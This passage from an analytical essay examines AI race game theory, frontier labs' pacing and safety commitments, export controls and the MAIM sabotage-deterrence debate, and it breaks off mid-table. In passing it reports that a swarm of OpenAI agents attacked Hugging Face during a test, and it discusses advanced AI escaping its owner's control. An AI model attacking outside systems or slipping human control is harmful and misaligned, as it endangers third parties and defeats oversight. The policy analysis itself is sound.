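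If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If everyone knows everything, the safety of the leading team is Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
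|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel, so it has no reason to cut.

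Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks. A team with a capability of 0.5 will win only if its rival is even weaker, so extra danger rarely makes it worse off, and it chooses a safety level of 25%. Disasters then happen mostly when both teams are weak.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, strong teams take risks too if they are close together. Suppose the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. The leader would choose 95% safety if it knew only its own capability, but it chooses 10% when it can see a rival just behind. Openness also makes some races safer in this model, because a leader that can see a gap of 1 or more chooses full safety. With µ at 2, only a quarter of races have such a gap, which isn't enough to make up for the close ones.

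Lower enmity can reverse the result. With enmity at 0.5, a gap of 0.5 is enough for full safety. In the fourth row of the table, openness cuts the risk from 56% to 42%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, µ at 2 and full enmity, the risk is 60% under ignorance and about 67% in both other settings.

The relevant comparison for an intelligence agency is between the last two columns, because no government can make its own laboratories forget what they have built. Armstrong and colleagues argued that total ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the task was or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 still can't measure everything their models can do, but they know far more than researchers did then.

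### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the outcome partly random. Their two states choose safety in the same way, but a state whose score is *k*₁ beats one whose score is *k*₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state half a point ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one.

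They found that openness about capabilities reduces the risk of disaster, compared with each state knowing only its own, when decisiveness is low or moderate. Openness raises the risk when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capabilities vary enough. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the effect of openness reverses when *m* is 6. With these values, the harm from openness is tiny at the extreme where the stronger side always wins, and the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% there whether or not the states know each other's capabilities. It is always at least as safe for states to know no one's capability, including their own, as for each to know only its own.

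The switch happens because open and secret races are dangerous for different reasons. An open race is dangerous when the rivals are nearly tied. If luck decides much of the outcome, cutting safety gains little, so close rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become careful again. In a secret race, the danger comes largely from weak states that take risks with safety because they suspect they are behind. As luck matters more, these states become careful more slowly than close rivals in an open race do.

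Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. Each state then gains less from its own caution, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If enmity is total, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and both states' precautions count equally, each takes half the precautions it would if only the winner's counted. This version fits AI better, since several companies release powerful models and any of them could cause an accident.

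Their historical cases show how the argument is meant to work. Khrushchev's unproven boasts led the United States, which believed it was behind, to build missiles quickly, from 40 by 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. Sputnik, by contrast, a public demonstration by a close rival, pushed the United States into a hurried satellite programme, with a failed launch in December 1957 and a success two months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and started no race. States such as Argentina and Brazil, openly far behind the nuclear powers, chose not to race.

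Each case fits one of the four combinations of secret or open, close or far apart, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the model. The sorting is also open to dispute, because it calls the missile race secret and the space race open, although the same type of Soviet rocket served as the missile and launched Sputnik. Khrushchev could not have calmed the Americans by proving his strength, because proof would have shown that he had almost no missiles.

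### When monitoring lets a leader wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the decision to deploy rather than the choice of precautions. In its model, two states race to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize, worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and the AI is safe with probability π. An unsafe AI does damage *D* to each state.

A state that deploys expects a payoff of π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. A state that waits while its rival deploys expects −(1 − π)*D*, because the disaster would hit it too. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out, and each state prefers to deploy first once *V* exceeds *I*/π. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

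With *I* at 1, π at 0.8 and *D* at 50, the region runs from a prize of 1.25 to one of 13.75. If the prize is worth 10, a state expects to lose 3 by deploying and 10 by letting the rival deploy. Doubling the size of the disaster raises the upper end of the region to 26.25 without making either state more careful.

This reasoning depends on the state believing that its rival will deploy if it waits. If both wait, neither loses anything, which is better than a loss of 3. Tan argues that reliable monitoring could therefore restrain a leader. If the leader could confirm that its rival was far from being able to deploy, it could do more safety research and wait until the expected gain was positive. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring could cause a sprint, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues for both claims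 in words and does not derive them from the equations.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such restraint with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while watching each other. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. For both firms, racing is worse than keeping pace with safety if the effective yearly risk of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the yearly growth in profits when both firms race. If safety progresses at half the firms' top speed and profits grow by 10% a year, the cut-off is 5%.

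In this model a large enough risk rules out permanent racing, the opposite of Tan's result. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model. The longer progress stays hidden, the harder it is to sustain restraint, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If undisclosed models run two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute guesses, a firm could race secretly for about two months before anyone could tell from its products. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) looks at firms that want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first.

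### The value of a small lead

Most of the disagreement comes from how much each model assumes a small lead is worth when rivals are close. In the 2013 model the slightest lead wins the whole prize, so two teams that can see they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary the value of a small lead, and openness can make the race safer or more dangerous depending on that value. In Tan's model the winner still takes the whole prize, so monitoring helps only while the rival is too far behind to claim it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. A firm that is slightly ahead earns slightly more, and knowing this helps both firms hold back. Their firms can also respond to each other's moves, whereas teams in the 2013 model and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose how safe to be only once.

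Researchers agree more about races in which one side is far ahead. A leader that knows it has a large lead usually has less reason to hurry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before making them safe. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Bitter enemies may be an exception, since Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

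So far a small lead in AI has brought little advantage. DeepSeek answered OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and Moonshot matched Grok 4's score with a small fraction of its estimated compute. On that evidence, openness about capabilities would probably make the race safer. But a lead can become more decisive during a race, and what rivals believe about how decisive it is matters as much as the truth. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States invested heavily and tested the first bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. An announcement that AGI is close could change behaviour in the same way, even if it is wrong.

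### What the models leave out

Spying rarely gives both sides the same knowledge, but the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu assume that the teams are always equally well informed. Neither model covers a government that has a source inside its rival's laboratory while the rival has none. Both also assume that whatever a team knows about a capability is correct. Real governments can be wrong, as the Americans were in 1960 when they thought they were behind but were ahead.

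In both models, capability and the budget behind it are each a single fixed number, but a real government that learns it is behind may spend more. Safety work in the models always reduces performance, although some real safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. States in the models also can't choose what to conceal, and they can't sabotage a rival, which is another way a state could respond to learning that it is behind.

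Nobody has tested any of these models against an actual AI race. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, as his equations predict. But the two governments would also have sped up if they had not believed the warnings.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game that comes closest to testing this. Participants' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on how their rivals had behaved. After accounting for those factors, their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict later choices. This supports the idea that news about a rival changes how much risk people take. But the finding came from exploratory analyses, which are better at suggesting explanations than confirming them, and a player in a game has much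 less to lose than a government.

### Is the danger in the waiting or in the speed?

Two chapters in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues take opposite sides on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are or how those rivals would react under pressure. A government in that position may assume the worst and strike early. Kreps would shorten the period by moving faster and more openly. She also expects AGI to help by simulating crises and warning leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

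Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the danger of an AI race is its speed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their 2025 safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies that had once held models back for many months were giving outside testers days or weeks. Speed also leaves governments less time to adapt. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military talks, whereas the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack on incomplete information.

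Kreps and Brundage are partly arguing about different futures. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long ambiguous period that going faster could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little of that period is left, and going faster would mostly cut into testing. His date looks early, since the best models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. His account of competition is also too bleak in one respect. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of rival companies voiced support. But voicing support is easy, and it doesn't show that any of them would slow down alone.

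Kreps's case depends on the premise that AGI's arrival would bring clarity, but her own historical example counts against it. She describes 1945 to 1962, the years after the atomic bomb arrived, as a time of deep uncertainty, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The missile gap also opened only after the Soviet Union had tested its first long-range missile.

AGI would be harder to detect than a bomb test, which leaves debris in the air. AGI has no agreed definition, as Kreps acknowledges, and no single event would mark its arrival. Even a published result can leave outsiders arguing about what a model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. A state could also keep its first AGI secret, and because the systems would keep improving after it arrived, rivals would have to guess at their capabilities again.

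Crisis simulations would help only if rivals trusted them, and a government would have reason to doubt forecasts from a system its adversary had built. Kreps herself warns that governments could compound flawed assumptions by relying too heavily on such systems.

Her plan also relies on the assumption that rivals would publish test results as they hurry and reveal enough about their computing power for others to follow their progress. She concedes that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could end up at a disadvantage, and a closer race makes that risk harder to accept. But the United States and China could publish the same test results and computing figures without training their next models any sooner.

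## Which strategies depend on a leader knowing the size of its lead?

AI companies and governments have written plans that apply only while they are ahead, or that aim to keep them ahead. A wrong estimate of the lead would ruin some of these plans but barely affect others, because the plans depend on knowing different things about the rival.

| Strategy | What its user must know | How exactly |
|---|---|---|
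| Spend a lead on safety work | Whether the rival would catch up during the delay | To within weeks, if the delay is nearly as long as the lead |
| Pause only while clearly ahead | Whether any competitor will soon have an equally powerful model | Yes or no, but with strong evidence about every competitor |
| Relax safeguards if a competitor does | What the competitor has released and how well it is protected | Well enough to compare safeguards, whatever the lead |
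| Help a rival that gets close first | The rival's chance of building AGI soon, and whether it is careful | Above or below about 50% |
| Keep a rival a set distance behind with export controls | The present lag, and how much a chip rule would change it | To within a few months |
| Race for a decisive advantage | The lead on some future date, and how much power it would bring | Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough |

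### What the companies promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's public rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, adds a second reason for dropping the promise. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability could force Anthropic to pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

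In the July 2026 text, Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic did not specify how many months count as "soon" or "significant".

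Both parts of the condition are hard to establish. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not be sure whether progress there had doubled in speed, so the company may not know whether its own models meet this definition. Anthropic also needs evidence about models that competitors have not built yet, including competitors that release nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. It admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" and will have to use its judgement.

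Anthropic's promise to delay requires it to act only when it has clear evidence, but a change in its beliefs is enough to end the delay. The less it knows about its competitors, the less the promise binds it, and a vague report of a secret Chinese project might be enough to end a delay. A company that would rather not wait also has little reason to look hard for evidence that would require it to. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its managers.

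In its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI could check much of this by testing the released system, without knowing how far ahead or behind it was. But it could not check how carefully a rival handles models the rival uses only internally.

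In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Nobody can know in advance whether it will, and experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Two well-informed analysts could put the chance at 30% and 70%, and whether OpenAI had to help would depend on which of them it believed.

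### A three-month pause

Suppose a leader's analysts estimate its lead at 4 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months. If their errors are normally distributed, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true lead is between 2 and 6 months. The leader is considering a 3-month pause for safety work, and it would lose its lead if the true figure is below 3 months. The chance of that is 31%, because 3 months is half a standard deviation below the estimate.

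Suppose the leader pays for better intelligence, which confirms the estimate of 4 months and halves the standard deviation. Three months is then one standard deviation below the estimate, and the risk falls to 16%. A leader willing to accept a 5% risk could pause for only about three weeks without the new intelligence, but for about ten weeks with it.

The remaining 16% comes from secrets the rival has kept, facts that even the rival doesn't know, such as what its newest model could do with better software around it, and uncertainty about how fast the rival will work over the next few months. If uncertainty about the rival's future speed alone contributes a standard deviation of 1.5 months, a complete account of its laboratories today would still leave a 25% risk, even if it confirmed the estimate.

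New intelligence may also change the estimate. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the United States had appeared comfortably ahead until DeepSeek released R1. The table shows how a report's result would change the risk of a 3-month pause.

| Estimated lead | Standard deviation | Chance that the pause loses the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, before the report | 2 months | 31% |
| 4 months, confirmed | 1 month | 16% |
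| 2.5 months | 1 month | 69% |
| 5.5 months | 1 month | 0.6% |

If the leader intends to pause regardless of the report's estimate, its risk of losing the lead, averaged over all possible reports, is still 31%, so the report is useful only if it can change the plan. Suppose the leader will pause only if the new estimate is 4 months or more. If the report always leaves a standard deviation of 1 month, the estimate will be that high half the time, and a pause will then lose the lead in only about 4% of cases. In the other half, the leader will have to forgo the pause or choose a shorter one.

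This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't react to the pause. If the rival responds by working 25% faster, a true lead of 3.75 months disappears in 3 months. The risk then rises from 16% to 40% for the leader with good intelligence, and from 31% to 45% for the leader without it. For the leader with good intelligence, this moderate reaction adds 24 percentage points of risk, more than the 15 points that halving the standard deviation removed.

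The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of that reaction by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In the model, two players each pause or race depending on four quantities: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. For some values both pause, and for others both race. In between, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. A leader needs to know which case it is in, but that depends partly on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe, and chip counts and test scores are poor evidence of a rival government's fears.

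### Holding a rival back, or racing ahead of it

Export controls can aim for a fixed lead or for the largest possible one. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but would now seek as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The new aim requires less knowledge, because officials need to know only that a rule slows the rival more than their own companies. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, took the same approach in urging senators to "maintain and extend America's lead".

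To keep a rival a chosen number of months behind, officials would have to know how much a chip shortage increases the lag in its models, and the evidence is discouraging. An analysis cited by Anthropic, and reported by The Decoder, put Huawei's total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. A government that halved the rival's chip supply would know it had made the rival's work harder, but not whether it had added one month to the lag or six.

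A government that will race at full speed in any case doesn't need to know the size of its lead to choose its speed, but it does need an estimate to judge whether the race is worth the danger. If it finishes only two weeks ahead, it may have accepted the risk of an untested system and won almost nothing. It also needs to know whether the rival could respond in time, perhaps by sabotage. Leaders who race for a decisive advantage often talk as if the size of the lead doesn't matter. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's reason for refusing to slow down, "whoever wins AI wins," and The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

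### From a better model to more power

Even a government that knew the exact size of its lead in AI models would be unsure how much stronger it was than its rival. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why people treat models as decisive while giving little attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

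CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes up the question by supposing that AGI exists or is close. The state that had it would still need to apply it to particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than other ways of doing them, and CNAS thinks that this could sometimes prove unworkable. It lists five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power:

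- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects further down the line

A government that lost control of its own AGI, or faced unrest over jobs lost to it, might end up worse off than the rival it was leading.

Slow adoption can also turn a lead in models into a military lag. Suppose the leader builds a useful model 4 months before its rival, but its armed forces need 18 months to buy, test and learn to use a system based on it. If the rival's forces need only 12, they will have a working system 16 months after the leader's model appeared, 2 months before the leader's forces do. Adoption times are probably harder to estimate than the gap between models. An estimate of the military lead combines both, so it is less certain than either.

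The delay is much shorter for some uses. A model that finds software flaws is useful to hackers almost immediately, and a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner build the next model. A few months' lead could therefore matter a great deal in cyber operations while making no visible difference to factories or armoured brigades. An intelligence agency can learn some facts, such as whether the rival's forces have bought a system and practised with it, but nobody can know how well the system would work in a war until one is fought.

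CNAS also considers what two rival governments would do when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to build it, when only one has it, and when both do. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is neither a single event nor visible. A strategy for the months when only one side has AGI is hard to carry out if neither side can tell when those months have begun.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

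In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which governments could use to slow the development of AI by AI. They wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), because society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026).

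The signatories want rivals to slow down together, so that nobody has to slow down while a rival carries on. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as saying that no single company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same view among the people running the laboratories. If rivals agreed to slow down together, a government would no longer have to know how many months ahead it was, but it would have to know whether the rival was keeping its promise.

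A rival's AI training is also hard to monitor. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. AI training is closer to an underground test, because only inspectors the rival has let in could tell what a data centre is computing.

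In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps, which require different knowledge of rivals.

Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, which it could do without knowing anything about its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits this step, so how far it can go depends on an estimate of that lead. The last step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, depends on verification.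 According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The best released Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months. If both countries advance at the same speed, a leader that delays a capability by more than its lead lets the rival get there first, whether the leader stops completely or works more slowly for several years. The United States therefore couldn't delay by a year alone and stay ahead, unless China advances more slowly or also slows down.

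In *America First*, mtslive notes that the call for worldwide coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they rely heavily on distilling American models, but otherwise they could pass those models within months.

Amodei does not rely on China slowing down voluntarily. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed down "absolutely correct". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September plan came with tighter chip restrictions and measures against distillation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian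 states must not build AI first. He proposed laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human researchers.

The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China by more than pacing slows America. Suppose the American and Chinese frontiers both rise by 12 points a year, with China 6 points behind, and pacing cuts the American rate to 8. If controls also cut the Chinese rate to 8, the gap lasts indefinitely. If they cut it only to 10, the gap closes in three years, and if they have no effect, it closes in 18 months. The government would have to work out which of these was happening while the differences between them were still smaller than the measurement error. After six months the gap would have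 shrunk by 0, 1 or 2 points, while Epoch AI's range for a single Chinese model was about 11 points wide.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports Amodei's reply that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. thezvi thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei does. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise argues that pacing need not end the West's dominance because China is too far behind. Both writers are judging how well China could push the frontier on its own. Neither government has accepted the pacing proposal. Trump refused, and Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times calling it an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance.

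### When an uncertain lead is good enough

A leader can pause without knowing its exact lead if losing the lead would do little harm. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead, multiplied by the harm of losing it, is less than the benefit of the safety work. The harm must therefore be less than 3.2 times the benefit if the risk is 31%, and less than 6.3 times if it is 16%. A leader who thinks the harm would be twice the benefit should pause at either risk, and one who thinks it would be ten times the benefit should not pause at either. A report that confirms the estimate changes the decision only for leaders who put the harm between 3.2 and 6.3 times the benefit.

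Losing the lead during a pause may well do the leader little harm. In the 31% of cases where the 3-month pause loses the lead, the rival catches up on average five to six weeks before the pause ends. If capability rises smoothly and the leader can resume work at any time, the leader will have fallen only slightly behind and may well catch up, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's reasoning models. But if the rival would reach a capability in those weeks that let it block the leader permanently, even a 5% risk of losing the lead might be too high. The leader can't learn which case applies from better intelligence about the rival, because the answer depends on a capability threshold that nobody has reached.

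Many precautions take so little time that the argument clearly applies to them. If a leader's estimated lead is 4 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months, an extra two weeks of testing before a release would lose the lead only about 4% of the time. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, incident reports and better protection of model weights hardly depend on the lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, collects measures of this sort. One of them, as the Institute for Progress describes it, is for the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare verification measures. If no slowdown ever happens, the government will have lost only some officials' time.

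Export controls intended to widen the gap as much as possible can also be chosen with a poor estimate of the lead, because the same rule makes sense whether the lag is four months or eight. Their main drawbacks, such as lost sales and a stronger incentive for China to make its own chips, don't depend much on the current lag. Relaxing a safeguard by mistake does little harm if the company can restore it the next day, as it can for a model on its own servers but not for one whose weights it has published.

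The argument is weakest for a long pause taken alone, for OpenAI's promise to join a rival, and for a race to a decisive advantage. In those cases a mistake may be impossible to correct, and the leader would find out too late. Preparation can reduce the harm somewhat. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Such a plan makes falling behind less disastrous, provided that the leader notices while there is still something useful to copy.

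## Can states deter each other's AI projects without seeing them clearly?

A government that fears losing an AI race could attack its rival's project instead of trying to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the prospect of such attacks can deter any state from trying to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

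Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's project to build superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of the AI, it may gain overwhelming power over its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and they think this threat will deter states from making a serious attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are exposed and hard to protect. Burying one could make construction three to five times slower and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

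They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or power plants to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Each side should know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

MAD requires a state to recognise incoming missiles, whereas MAIM requires it to recognise a dangerous research project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish "destabilizing" projects from acceptable ones, such as data centres that only serve customers. States would tell them apart by spying, and could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The project they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. Even a tenfold speedup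 in research would fit a decade of progress into a year.

### What an outsider would have to notice

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks states will often fail to recognise such a project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data could matter as much. He cites DeepSeek's R1 as an example of progress that these signs would not reveal. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a threat and start sabotaging it, or they might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead.

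Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered their critics a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence and would tempt rivals to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They add that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections, agreed escalation ladders and talks about thresholds.

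Hendrycks and Khoja are right about where the uncertainty comes from. But a government that adopts MAIM prepares its sabotage in advance and regards it as the normal response to a threatening project, so a misreading is more likely to lead to an attack. MAIM makes a race safer only if the talks and inspections start early enough to prevent such misreadings. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to bring about both, since states otherwise have little reason to accept inspections.

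Arnold also objects that development is scattered across at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, and that Chinese laboratories are hard to infiltrate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. This reply is stronger for a recursion than for ordinary training, because a fairly small site can train a capable model. The recursion Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, with 10,000 AI researchers each working 100 times as fast as a person, would probably need a much larger site. Foreign analysts could find the building, but they would still have to work out whether its chips were doing research or serving customers.

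### How much warning there would be

A breakthrough could also come faster than a rival can detect it. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes human ability by a wide margin within minutes, hours or days. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion, in which AI improves AI, might take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

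Even on their figures, there may be little time. If research runs at ten times its normal speed, a rival will make five years' worth of ordinary progress in the six months an agency might take to confirm a report. METR's uncertainty about the pace of research at Anthropic suggests that the start of a recursion would also be hard to date. It would be easier to tell whether people have stopped doing the research, but only someone inside the laboratory could do so.

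Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on an earlier trigger if a recursion proves too fast to serve as one. An earlier trigger would give more warning, but harmless projects would set it off more often.

Arnold thinks short warning times could lead to a spiral. Each side may expect to be attacked if its rival believes it is close to superintelligence, and so decide that it had better attack first.

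### Spying that looks like preparation

Arnold's last objection is that the spying MAIM requires could provoke a crisis. An agency that enters a laboratory's network to monitor progress can also steal what it finds. The laboratory's government would respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that made its AI look less advanced.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it as part of their job. That is true, but a government that finds an intruder cannot easily tell monitoring from theft or from preparation for sabotage. If its rival has announced a policy of sabotage, the government has more reason to assume the intruder is preparing for it. Inspection could replace some of this spying, but it would expose other secrets.

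A leading state could also deliberately make its AI progress hard to judge. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, describe a strategy in which the United States would do this while protecting its projects and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and escalation ladders.

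### Unclear lines and poor eyesight

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. One is that a nuclear weapon will not launch itself, whereas an advanced AI might escape its owner's control. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about losing control of AI. The table lists the other six conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM by Wildeford and Delaney | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
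|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch | A rival can creep forward in small steps | Fully autonomous AI research is a usable line, and talks can refine others |
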